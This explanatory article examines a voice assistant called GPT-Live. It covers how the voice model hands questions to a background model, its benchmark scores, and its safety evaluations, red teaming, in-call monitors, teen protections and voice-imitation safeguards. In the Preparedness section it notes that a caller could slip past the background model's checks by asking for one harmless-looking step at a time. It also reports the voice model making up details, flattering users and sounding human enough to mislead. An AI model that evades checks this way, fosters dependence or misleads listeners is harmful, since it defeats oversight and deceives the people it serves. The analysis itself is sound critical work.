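The correction should make GPT-Live delegate again. Two searches may then be running, each with its own identifier, and the one for Friday may finish first. OpenAI leaves it to the application to keep track of Saturday as the current request and discard the result for Friday. Otherwise GPT-Live might read out Friday's hours to someone who has just asked about Saturday. If the request was for a booking, the application also has to cancel the old booking and confirm that the cancellation succeeded before GPT-Live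 tells the user it's cancelled.

In ChatGPT, OpenAI has to do this bookkeeping itself. It hasn't described how.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Joi-Bench-Task*, tested how well GPT-Live-1 copes with such changes. The researchers, from the Chinese company Tencent, connected it through the API to GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer background model than ChatGPT had at launch. A simulated user made five requests at once, which took between 5 and 60 seconds to carry out, and then changed something while the work was running. Each kind of change had 20 conversations:

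| Change | GPT-Live-1 followed the change | GPT-Live-1 reported every result still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Hear one result first | 80% | 85% |
| Drop a request | 40% | 90% |
| Add a request | 75% | 55% |

GPT-Live-1 was worst at dropping a request the user no longer wanted. It reported the unwanted result in 12 of 20 conversations (60 percent). The four other commercial voice systems in the test, including two of OpenAI's own turn-based models, did so in 5 to 15 percent. Even with so few conversations, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

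The failure closely resembles the Friday search, where work continues in the background and nothing discards its result. OpenAI expects applications to filter out old results, so the way the test connected the two models may be partly to blame. ChatGPT could do better if its own software filters them well.

Voice models also make related mistakes in the middle of an answer. *EchoChain* (2026) describes models that acknowledge a correction but continue with the old assumption, or briefly follow the correction and then return to their original plan. The museum visitor, for example, might hear "Saturday, got it" and then get advice about Friday.

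### Instant, Medium and High

At launch, GPT-Live sent delegated questions to GPT-5.5 Instant on the Instant setting and to GPT-5.5 Thinking on Medium and High. Medium and High differed only in reasoning effort, which determines how much the model reasons before it answers.

The voice model is the same at all three settings. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether a higher setting makes it more likely to delegate.

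High effort suits comparing two mortgage offers better than looking up a museum's hours, since a search result needs little reasoning. It also means a longer wait, though OpenAI didn't publish typical times. In the API, developers choose the background model and its effort separately, and OpenAI recommends lower effort when it is enough to complete the task reliably.

### What the July scores measured

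OpenAI's test results at launch showed huge improvements over Advanced Voice Mode. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* gives the scores for GPT-Live-1 on High:

| Test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 on High |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 45.3% | 84.2% |
| BrowseComp | 0.7% | 75.2% |

GPQA contains expert-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They normally have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. Advanced Voice Mode scored only about 20 points higher.

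BrowseComp tests whether a system can find obscure information on the web, which usually takes many searches. Advanced Voice Mode could search the web but almost never found the answer.

These scores mostly reflect the background model. The rise on BrowseComp from 0.7 to 75.2 percent must have come from GPT-5.5 Thinking, which can plan a series of searches and check what it finds, rather than from better turn-taking. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* also notes that the biggest gains were on tasks that GPT-Live passed to GPT-5.5. The voice model still had to understand the question, delegate it and report the answer correctly, so the high scores suggest that the handover usually worked. Comparing them with GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions in text would show how much accuracy was lost in the handover.

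Nearly every question in these tests is hard, so a voice model that delegated everything would do very well. Real conversations mix small talk, easy questions and questions that only sound easy, and the tests don't show how well GPT-Live tells them apart. The scores also come from the High setting, which free users don't have.

τ³-Voice Telecom comes closer to a real conversation. In this test, a voice agent handles a telephone company's support calls, which take several turns and require it to act on what the customer says. OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 did better than Advanced Voice Mode. It used an internal variant in which its latest reasoning models powered the simulated customer, so the result isn't directly comparable with those from the standard test.

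Yu and colleagues provide a cleaner measurement for their own system because they tested its voice model with and without help. The voice model answered 23.6 percent of HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, on its own and 46.1 percent when it could delegate to GPT-4o. On the easier TriviaQA questions, delegation raised the figure from 68.5 to 80.2 percent. A background model helps most with questions the voice model can't handle, and GPQA and BrowseComp consist of such questions.

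### Quick replies and easier upgrades

A single voice model that reasoned as well as GPT-5.5 would probably have to be larger, so even a brief "mhmm" would take more computation. Splitting the work between two models lets GPT-Live answer simple remarks immediately and take longer on difficult questions.

OpenAI can also replace the background model without retraining the voice, which wasn't possible with Advanced Voice Mode's single network.

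A better background model sometimes improves the whole system less than one might expect. *Duopra* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) tested a full-duplex voice model with two different background models on 100 recordings of people making requests, with natural hesitations and corrections. The share of requests the system completed equals how often the voice model got the background model to act, multiplied by how often the result was then right.

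| Background model | Led to an action | Correct, if it acted | Completed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 51.5% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.0% | 64.1% | 49.3% |

The stronger model was right more often when it acted, but the system acted on fewer requests. The overall improvement wasn't statistically significant.

The same voice model completed 47.7 percent of the requests when it used the tools itself, without a background model. A well-trained voice model may not need to delegate simple actions, such as adding a tablet to a shopping basket. This fits the results from Yu and colleagues, where delegation made the biggest difference on hard questions.

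### Failing to ask

The most basic weakness of a paired system is that the background model can't help if the voice model doesn't pass it the question. Chen and colleagues call this the "hand-off ceiling". They tested Realtime-Venus-Audio, a voice model from the Chinese company Ant Group, with its own delegation software. Every session required the model to pass on a request, but it did so in only 11 percent of them. Its success rate was 4.7 percent, and even a perfect background model couldn't have raised that above 11 percent.

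This was an extreme case, and the researchers present it as a problem with that setup. They then trained the voice model to make requests, which raised the success rate to 44.7 percent with the same background model. Nearly all of the improvement came from requests that the original system never acted on.

Recognising that it can't answer a factual question is harder for a voice model than recognising that it needs a tool. Yu and colleagues had their voice model's underlying language model answer each training question several times, then trained the voice model to delegate the questions that the language model usually got wrong. Given one TriviaQA question that the voice model could answer and one that it couldn't, the resulting signal would rank the two correctly about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing.

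In normal use, the voice model delegated a quarter of the TriviaQA questions and got 80.2 percent right overall. GPT-4o, its background model, scored 93.2 percent. When the researchers forced the voice model to delegate, its spoken answer matched GPT-4o's 98.6 percent of the time, so most of the 13-point gap probably came from questions it should have delegated but answered itself.

Moshi-RAG, one of the two other voice agents in that comparison, looked something up for almost every question. The other, Nvidia's VoiceChat, calls tools itself instead of going through a second model. It looked something up for only 1.2 percent of the TriviaQA questions and scored 38.6 percent. Delegating everything is safer for accuracy, but it makes even easy answers slow and expensive. Yu and colleagues also tried delegating everything in simulated customer-service calls, where it raised the success rate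 from 57 to 65 percent. About 29 percent of those delegations didn't use any tools, which suggests that many were unnecessary.

GPT-Live-1 seems reliable when a request plainly needs a tool. In the test by He and colleagues, it chose the right tool with the right details on the first attempt in all 60 conversations that needed one tool, and in 71 of the 80 that needed several. But tasks like checking an order or finding a charging station can't be done from memory, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-Live delegates a factual question when it could give a plausible but wrong answer itself. Neither the launch post nor the system card reports how often GPT-Live delegates.

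### Filling the time

When a voice model has nothing to report, silence can make the user think the connection has dropped, but repeatedly saying "still looking" is annoying.

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes a system in which a second, lighter process turns the ongoing reasoning into short spoken progress remarks. The system greatly reduced silence and kept most of the benefit of reasoning before answering. The researchers haven't yet compared these remarks with generic fillers such as "one moment", so it isn't clear whether users would prefer the remarks.

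KAME, another paired system, sends updates to its voice model more often. According to *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026), KAME's background model sends revised text every 100 to 500 milliseconds, and the voice model is trained to base its speech on that text. This shortens the wait, but the first versions of an answer are the most likely to change.

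Developers can send GPT-Live progress notes, which it may or may not mention. OpenAI advises them to send one when there is a useful change to report, such as a completed step or a significant delay. OpenAI hasn't said whether ChatGPT's background model sends such notes.

Talking can also delay the answer. A study by He and colleagues measured how long a finished result waited before the voice system began to report it. GPT-Live-1 took 3.9 seconds on average with one task, the fastest of the five systems, and 33.7 seconds with several. One reason is that a system may still be asking about the details of one request when the result of another comes in. GPT-Live-1 also failed to answer 7.5 percent of the simulated user's questions about progress, the worst of the five, though that was only three questions.

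### Shortening the answer

Suppose the background model finds that the museum is open until ten on Friday but admits only adults after six. GPT-Live might say, "Yes, it's open until ten," which is true but would mislead a parent planning to bring a child.

Spoken answers have to be short, so they leave things out. Details can be lost when the background model condenses what it found, and again when GPT-Live paraphrases the result. In sample code that connects GPT-Live-1 to its coding agent, OpenAI tells the agent to "Reply in two short spoken sentences." That may be enough for a simple question about a program, but the agent could easily drop a qualification before the answer reaches the voice model.

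The voice model can also change the answers it receives from the background model. When Yu and colleagues forced their voice model to delegate, its spoken answer disagreed with the background model's in 1.4 percent of cases on TriviaQA, 5.5 percent on HotpotQA and 6.4 percent on HaluEval, another set of factual questions. These answers were mostly short facts, and a voice model would probably alter an explanation with several conditions more often.

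The voice model had more trouble with longer tasks. In simulated customer-service calls, it often made up details or contradicted what the background model had told it. It scored 0.83 on the researchers' measure of hallucination, where lower is better. Training that penalised such mistakes and breaches of company policy reduced the score to 0.62, but the model also delegated more often. GPT-Realtime-1.5, an OpenAI voice model used for comparison, scored 0.55, so the problem isn't unique to paired systems.

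He and colleagues tested another way information can be lost, when the user interrupts the voice model's report of five items and the model has to pick up where it left off. GPT-Live-1 did best of the five systems. After a pause, it always resumed and left nothing out. After a question from the user, it resumed in 90 percent of conversations and omitted 7 percent of the items, while the next best system omitted 40 percent. To resume correctly, a voice model has to keep track of what the user has heard, since some of the audio it sent may not have played before the interruption.

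That test used a fixed list of items, so the researchers could count omissions. They didn't test whether GPT-Live keeps important qualifications when it condenses a long answer. Users can't easily check this by ear, because an answer that leaves out "adults only after six" sounds just as complete as one that includes it.

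## Safety tests and safeguards at launch

OpenAI reported GPT-Live's safety tests in a five-page system card on launch day, July 8. It ran the tests with delegation available, as in ChatGPT, so the scores reflect the voice model and its background model together. It compared GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode's main model, and GPT-Live-1 mini with Advanced Voice Mode's smaller model.

### Two sets of difficult prompts

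For the first set, OpenAI used recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations. It checked that their permission still applied and took steps to remove personal details. In each category, it built the test around cases that Advanced Voice Mode hadn't handled ideally.

The second set uses synthetic speech. OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies, focusing on the boundaries of what they allow, and converted the text to audio. This allowed OpenAI to test situations that rarely occur in real recordings. It again concentrated on the areas where it expected its existing models to do worst.

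In the table, each cell gives the older model's score first and the GPT-Live score second. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1.

| Category | GPT-Live-1, recordings | GPT-Live-1, synthetic | GPT-Live-1 mini, recordings | GPT-Live-1 mini, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
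| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Gore | – | 0.61 → 0.97 | – | 0.80 → 0.96 |
| Hate | – | 0.87 → 1.00 | – | 0.82 → 0.98 |

Both new models did better than their predecessors in every category on synthetic speech. On the recordings, they showed large gains for illicit behaviour and self-harm but little or no improvement in most other categories. The mini version, which free users got, did worse than GPT-Live-1 on recordings about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, the conversations where people are likely to be most vulnerable.

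OpenAI didn't define the score in the voice card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that, for text models, other language models grade the replies, and the score is the share that don't break the relevant policy. If the voice tests work the same way, a score of 0.82 means that 18 percent of replies broke the policy. The mental health test for text models covers signs of delusions, psychosis and mania, so a good score on it wouldn't show that a model responds well to someone with depression.

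Building a test around one model's weak cases also gives any other model an advantage. Suppose two models each fail in 10 percent of conversations, but in different ones. A test made only from the first model's failures would make the second look far better, although the two are equally good overall. Some of GPT-Live's improvement on the recordings may come from this effect.

The effect is probably smaller here than it could have been, since Advanced Voice Mode still scored at least 0.88 in five of the six categories. Many of its "not ideal" replies may have been clumsy without breaking a policy, or OpenAI may have improved the model since then, as the comparison with GPT-Live used the latest versions. When OpenAI built a similar emotional reliance test for text, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored only 0.507.

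### Emotional reliance

On the recordings, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for its predecessor, which means the share of replies that fell short rose from 12 to 18 percent. OpenAI calls this a slight regression and says it isn't statistically significant. The choice of recordings should have favoured GPT-Live-1, so the lower score is harder to dismiss.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of recordings. A drop from 0.88 to 0.82 would be statistically significant by the usual standard with about 270 recordings per model, so the test probably used fewer. With 200 recordings per model, the margin of error would run from a 13-point drop to a 1-point gain, so the result could reflect no change or a considerable decline.

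On synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91, up from 0.72. A difference that large would be statistically significant with only about 30 prompts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test set was even smaller.

OpenAI attributes the contrast to the kinds of conversation in the two sets. It constructed the synthetic prompts to present clear risks. The recordings are often more ambiguous, have longer histories, and include persistent attempts to elicit unsafe replies. OpenAI says failures in the recordings can be subtler and less severe but still matter. It warns that a good result on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use.

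As an invented example, a synthetic prompt might be "Promise you love me more than my wife does." The model only has to decline kindly. In a recording, someone might chat about their day for half an hour and then mention that they'd rather stay in and talk to ChatGPT than go to a friend's birthday. The reply "That sounds cosy, what shall we talk about?" is a friendly answer to an ordinary remark, but it also encourages the person to stay at home.

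GPT-Live may also do best on the synthetic prompts because they resemble its training. OpenAI wrote them from its safety policies and presumably trained the model on the same policies. Delegation could also contribute. Requests for dangerous instructions often need specialist knowledge, so GPT-Live is likely to pass them to GPT-5.5, which has its own safety training. There is little reason to delegate a conversation about loneliness. That would fit the big improvement for illicit behaviour, but self-harm scores also rose, and those conversations don't obviously need delegation either.

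The test that used recordings is the more relevant of the two for someone who talks to ChatGPT for an hour a day, and neither version showed an improvement on it. Earlier studies of attachment to chatbots had linked heavy use with dependence, so this was one of the areas where an improvement would have mattered most.

### From test scores to real conversations

These scores don't measure how often the model gives unsafe replies in everyday use. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, an earlier text model, it explained that such tests use conversations close to a "worst case", often very long ones in which a previous model has already behaved badly. Measurements in live use show how common a problem is.

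OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much more often a model can break a policy on a difficult test than in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on a difficult test for harassment, so nearly 18 percent of its replies broke the policy. OpenAI also took conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and estimated that about 0.056 percent of turns might break the same policy. The rate on the test was more than 300 times this estimate, which OpenAI called experimental. OpenAI published no similar estimate for GPT-Live.

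For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also ran tests in which a simulated user reacts to each reply over a long conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. These tests check every reply because some problems develop gradually. The voice card has no results from such a test. The recordings partly make up for this, since some include long histories, but the people in them were reacting to the model they were talking to at the time, so the recordings can't show how they would have responded to GPT-Live.

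It's also unclear whether the voice tests cover how GPT-Live sounds. OpenAI says it transcribes the recordings, generates the model's response and evaluates that response for safety, but it doesn't say whether the graders receive audio or only text. Its tests for text models check a reply's content against written policies, so the voice scores most likely reflect only the words.

GPT-Live brings new risks that depend on tone and timing. "I'm always here for you" can sound polite or intimate depending on the voice. If a user says his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts, a misplaced "yeah" could strengthen the delusion. If someone is trying to talk about suicide, an interruption could make them stop. A test that grades one finished reply would probably miss both of these timing failures.

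It is unclear how much a voice's tone affects people. The earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab detected no significant difference between an engaging voice and a neutral one, but both voices were turn-based.

### Red teaming

OpenAI had internal and external red teamers, people who deliberately probe a model for problems, test GPT-Live in several languages. Such testers can notice problems of tone and timing that don't show up in a transcript. They did the first round before the model had any safety training, to see what it would do by default, and two more as OpenAI added protections. In all three rounds, they tested the model without the separate software that monitors calls in ChatGPT.

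GPT-Live's safety tests covered problems specific to sound, including voices that seem to belong to a child, impersonation, identifying a speaker or their sensitive traits from their voice, and altered audio. The tests also covered self-harm, emotional reliance, scams and manipulation.

The first round showed OpenAI which areas needed the most work, including sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. In some other areas, such as voice cloning and impersonation, the model followed the policies without extra training. OpenAI says the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust.

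It gave no numbers to support this. The card omits how many people took part, how long they spent, which languages they used and how often they got an unsafe reply. Emotional reliance was one of OpenAI's priorities after the first round, yet it was the category in which GPT-Live-1's score on recordings fell. Both findings could be true if the fixes work against deliberate attacks but help less in long, ambiguous conversations.

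### Safeguards during a call

ChatGPT has a second safeguard outside the model: automated checks that examine what the user says and what GPT-Live generates during the conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the model towards a safer reply, possibly without the user noticing. It can also interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call.

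Safety checks have little time to act on speech. An app can sometimes remove a written reply before the user has read it, but it can't take back words the user has already heard. At 150 words a minute, a check that took two seconds to react would let about five words through, which could be just the start of a long explanation or an entire cruel remark. OpenAI hasn't said how quickly the checks work, how often they miss something, or how often they stop a harmless conversation.

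Ending the call is useful against someone who keeps asking for dangerous information. It is riskier when the user is in distress and may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. OpenAI says it adapted ChatGPT's existing support for people at risk of self-harm to voice, including by offering expert-vetted crisis helplines. A helpline number is easier to use on a screen than from memory, but someone driving or walking with the phone in a pocket may only hear the spoken message.

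OpenAI doesn't say whether these checks were active when it measured the scores in the table. If they weren't, users should hear fewer unsafe replies than the scores imply. The checks are likely to help most with obvious violations, such as instructions for a weapon, and least with emotional reliance, where each sentence may be harmless and only the pattern over weeks is a problem. OpenAI said at launch that it was starting longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance to find such patterns.

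### Teenagers

OpenAI trained GPT-Live to give age-appropriate replies to teenagers and let parents decide whether their child could use ChatGPT Voice. Voice is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, and a parent can turn it off only after linking their account to the teenager's. The teenager can end the link at any time. The parent is then notified but can no longer manage the settings.

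Linked parents may also receive an alert if their child seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Trained reviewers look at the concern first, and the alert doesn't include the conversation. OpenAI says it may not identify every concern and that the alerts aren't real-time monitoring, so parents can't count on hearing about an emergency as it happens.

The July card has no separate scores for teenagers. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced that the company was adding tests for under-18s to its system cards. It also introduced stricter rules relevant to a lifelike voice: ChatGPT should avoid romantic talk with under-18s, should not encourage them to depend on it emotionally, and should not suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. The teen protections apply if users say they are 13 to 17 or if ChatGPT's software estimates that they are under 18.

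The Youth AI Safety Institute, an outside group, found serious gaps in these protections. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should. It refused explicit sexual roleplay, as OpenAI had promised, but still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person.

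OpenAI disputed the results. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts on new accounts, since OpenAI's help page warns that alerts may not work for the first few hours after linking. It less easily explains the missed crisis referrals, which don't depend on a linked parent. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. The Institute's assessment concerns ChatGPT's teen mode in general, so it is only indirect evidence about GPT-Live.

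### Imitating real people

A single network that both processes and generates speech could in principle copy a voice from its input. OpenAI had already assessed this risk in the *GPT-4o System Card*, which calls it "unauthorized voice generation".

GPT-Live's fixed set of voices and its safeguards against imitation should stop users from making it speak in a politician's voice or copy a relative's voice from a recording they play. They don't address disputes like the one over Sky, which involved a complaint that one of OpenAI's own voices resembled an actress's. When OpenAI later let selected developers make voices from recordings, it required the speaker to record a statement of consent in the same voice as the sample.

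On July 31, OpenAI began adding SynthID, a watermark that software can detect, to supported audio from ChatGPT Voice. Anyone can check a supported audio file with OpenAI's public verification tool. This could help a journalist who receives a suspicious recording, but people can only use the tool if they have the file and think to check it. The watermark doesn't warn someone who hears the voice through a loudspeaker.

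### The Preparedness Framework decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers risks of much more serious harm. It tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to advance AI research. A model that OpenAI rates "High" in any of them needs additional safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither GPT-Live-1 nor the mini version could plausibly be High in any category when working without delegation.

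That condition matters because even free ChatGPT users could reach a High-capability model through GPT-Live. On the free plan, GPT-Live could call on GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI treats as High in both cybersecurity and the biological and chemical category, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

OpenAI argues that the background model provides the safeguards. If a caller asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the voice model can either answer from its own knowledge or delegate the request to GPT-5.5. OpenAI judged the voice model too weak to give much help on its own. If it delegates, GPT-5.5's safety training and other protections apply as they would to a typed request. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI also added monitors that can interrupt or end a call, and it can restrict people who repeatedly abuse the service.

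For cybersecurity, OpenAI relied partly on the voice models' limited tools at launch, so any serious attack would have to go through the background model. OpenAI promised to reconsider the safeguards before giving the voice models more tools. It ran no tests of AI self-improvement because both versions were weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

The argument is strongest for requests that need expert knowledge or tools, since GPT-Live has to delegate those to be of much use. Even then, the background model must receive enough of the conversation to recognise the danger. A caller could ask for one harmless-looking step at a time, and a transcript might not show that someone asking about medication was crying. GPT-Live can provide companionship and flatter users without delegating, so GPT-5.5's safeguards offer little protection against emotional reliance. Outside ChatGPT, the safeguards also depend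 on which background model the developer uses, because OpenAI has let developers connect GPT-Live-1 to other companies' models since September.

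## Reviews, and the worry that the voice passes for a person

Early reviewers mostly liked GPT-Live, and were struck more by how it talked than by what it said. The writer of Engadget's hands-on guide, who normally prefers typing, was most impressed by how soon they stopped thinking about the fact that they were talking to an AI. During longer questions, GPT-Live almost seemed to anticipate what they would say next. They found that the Medium and High settings added only "a split second or two" to the wait. This is a useful estimate because OpenAI hasn't published typical times, but the wait surely depends on the question.

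The guide also says that ChatGPT no longer cuts people off mid-sentence, but OpenAI's own help page warns about interruptions during long pauses.

ZDNET's tester wrote that the upgrade "almost felt human". According to Ainauten's *I tested ChatGPT's Live Voice upgrade, and it almost felt human*, an automated summary of the ZDNET article, it felt that way only "in moments", because of shorter pauses, smoother turn-taking and small listening cues. These all concern timing, and ChatGPT had already had an expressive voice since 2024, so full-duplex operation is a plausible reason for the change.

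In TechRadar's *I've heard ChatGPT's new voice mode that's rolling out today*, Barlow (2026) thought the new voice sounded smarter and more human. His colleague David Nield was also positive in *I've spent hours with ChatGPT's new voice mode and am already impressed*, though he noted that OpenAI had acknowledged some early bugs.

In Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT's new voice mode to translate the World Cup*, Amanda Caswell describes having GPT-Live translate football matches as she watched. She also describes using it to brainstorm, to practise a language and to talk through her thoughts without interruption. She planned to use it for all the remaining matches. Football commentary is hard to translate because commentators rarely stop talking. But a viewer who needs the translation usually can't tell whether it is right, so her enthusiasm isn't good evidence of accuracy.

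Nield and Caswell published their articles the day after launch. Habits that are charming on the first day may grate after a month.

### Complaints

About nine hours after the launch, the Chinese technology site TMTPost published an article arguing that voice assistants must learn to shut up as well as to talk. Its title, *OpenAI的新语音模型，先把用户烦到了*, translates roughly as "OpenAI's new voice model has annoyed users first".

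Becca Caddy's count of filler noises and the laugh that Willison found rude both support this, but ZDNET's tester liked the small listening cues. People differ in how much murmuring they want from a listener, and the right amount probably also depends on the task. Someone describing a bad day may welcome a "mhmm" that would irritate someone reading out a list of numbers.

Other users preferred the old voices, and in November they protested against OpenAI's plan to remove Advanced and Standard Voice Mode on December 11. TechRadar quoted one of them in the headline *I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me*, and Zazoom's Italian-language *ChatGpt cambia voce e gli utenti si ribellano* (2026) also covered the protests. Neither headline gives the number of people who objected, but in OpenAI's preference test, GPT-Live-1 did not win about a quarter of its comparisons with Advanced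 Voice Mode. ChatGPT has so many users that even a much smaller minority would be a lot of people.

### Gemini Live and Doubao

Sina's *GPT-Live实测* (2026), a hands-on article from China, concluded that GPT-Live had caught up with Google's Gemini Live and with Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance, and was stronger on a few points. It said ChatGPT had been late to catch up.

The day after launch, Android Authority's *ChatGPT just got a Gemini Live rival that can actually keep talking* (2026) singled out GPT-Live's ability to continue a conversation while it works on a hard question. TechRadar's *Gemini Live just got a major upgrade* reports that Google's August update helped Gemini Live handle interruptions, visuals and multiple languages. In late September, Wankhede's *Gemini Live vs. ChatGPT Voice* (2026) started from the premise that both assistants had begun to speak more naturally.

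The clearest difference was that Gemini Live offered camera and screen sharing, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out, while GPT-Live had neither. Someone with a leaking tap could show it to Gemini Live on camera while they talked, but with GPT-Live they had to send a photo or describe the leak.

### Believing what the voice says

The Deep View praised GPT-Live but worried that people are more likely to believe it because it sounds human, even though it still makes things up like every other AI model. Ainauten similarly warned that a confident voice can make weak answers seem more trustworthy. OpenAI raised the same concern about GPT-4o in 2024.

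Timing could contribute to this. People who are unsure often hesitate, and listeners notice. A voice model can give a wrong answer from memory as promptly and smoothly as a correct one, so listeners lose that clue. Adding an "um" wouldn't help unless the model said it when it was uncertain. ChatGPT keeps a transcript, but listeners can't easily go back over a sentence or check a source while they're walking or driving.

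The consequences depend on what people ask. The Deep View describes an Oxford Internet Institute survey of 2,000 British adults, in which two-thirds used language models for health information and 38 percent for advice on personal relationships. Among regular users, 31 percent had used them for emotional support. The survey covered chatbots in general, not just voice, but a reassuring wrong answer on these subjects could do real harm.

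With GPT-5.5 behind it, GPT-Live also got far more expert science questions right than Advanced Voice Mode did. If people trust the new voice more because it is right more often, the extra trust is reasonable. But they may also trust it more when its answers are no more accurate than before, including answers the voice model gives without delegating.

OpenAI's preference test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measured how much people enjoyed the conversation. A better experiment would present the same correct and incorrect answers as text, in an obviously synthetic voice, and in GPT-Live's voice. If people accepted more of the incorrect answers in GPT-Live's voice, the worry would be justified.

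### People who don't know that a machine is speaking

Someone who taps the voice icon in ChatGPT knows that software will answer, but other people who hear it may not realize this. For example, a user might put ChatGPT on speaker during a family call or use it to translate a conversation with a stranger.

The best-known dispute over a voice passing for a person was about another product, Google's Duplex. In May 2018, Google demonstrated the system, which phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment. It said "mm-hmm" at a suitable moment, the audience laughed, and the person at the salon gave no sign of realising the caller was a machine. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" and objected particularly to the hesitation sounds, which she thought were meant to deceive. Google then said that Duplex would identify itself.

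Duplex handled only a few narrow tasks, such as reservations, while GPT-Live can discuss almost anything. Since September, OpenAI has also let businesses build GPT-Live-1 into their own voice agents, so people can now encounter it without opening ChatGPT.

OpenAI's preset voices make it hard to impersonate a particular person, but a listener may still mistake the voice for a real person they haven't met. Someone who uses a preset such as Cove every day may recognise it as ChatGPT on the telephone, but a listener who has never used ChatGPT wouldn't have that warning.

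### Whether software should sound human

Some critics object to the imitation itself, even when it causes no immediate loss. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared artificial people to counterfeit money. Forged banknotes harm whoever ends up with them, and enough of them make everyone doubt real money. He feared that convincing artificial people would damage trust between real ones in the same way. He wanted laws against making artificial people or passing them off as real.

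ChatGPT Voice isn't a counterfeit in this sense for someone who knows it is software, just as an actor doesn't deceive an audience that bought tickets. But Dennett also worried about how readily people treat anything that talks sensibly as a person, and the Engadget writer's experience suggests that knowing GPT-Live is software may not prevent this.

In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed a remedy, which is to run the voices of talking machines through a ring modulator, an audio effect used for robots in old science fiction. It multiplies the voice's sound wave by a steady low tone, which turns each frequency in the voice into two, one higher and one lower by the frequency of the tone. For example, a 50-hertz tone turns a component at 120 hertz into components at 70 and 170 hertz. The frequencies in a vowel are normally multiples of a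 single pitch. The effect breaks that pattern, which makes the voice sound metallic but leaves the words intelligible.

With this effect, a bystander would know within a second or so that a machine was speaking, whatever the language. It would also work on a loudspeaker, unlike an inaudible watermark. But a fraudster could leave the effect out, so people who learned to rely on it might become more trusting of voices without it. Many users would find it tiresome, and a language learner needs a natural voice to copy.

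OpenAI presents language practice and hands-free help as uses for GPT-Live, and both benefit from natural timing. Language learners need the model to wait while they search for a word. So do people who stammer or whose speech is slow after a stroke. They may also find typing difficult, and better timing can determine whether they can use the product at all.

These benefits don't depend on every human feature of the voice. OpenAI could keep the patient timing and the ability to stop when interrupted, but leave out the laughs, the breaths and most of the "yeeeahs". Putting the voice through a ring modulator wouldn't affect the timing either. Accessibility is therefore a much stronger argument for full-duplex conversation than for a voice that a bystander could mistake for a person's.

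### Can listeners tell?

*ChatGPT mówi teraz jak człowiek. Nie rozpoznasz, że to bot* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, says in its headline that readers won't recognise the voice as a bot. The article explains how GPT-Live works but includes no test of this claim.

Researchers have tested it for recordings of other AI voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played people short clips of 80 voices, half of them human. Some of the AI voices were clones, made to copy a particular person, and the others had no specific human original. Listeners had to decide whether each voice was human or AI:

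| Voice | Judged to be human |
|---|---|
| Real people | 62% |
| Clones of real people | 58% |
| AI voices without a human original | 41% |

Listeners recognized only 62 percent of the real people as human, so that is the baseline for the other figures. On an equal mix of real people and clones, these listeners would be right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. With the other kind of AI voice in place of the clones, they would be right about 60 percent of the time.

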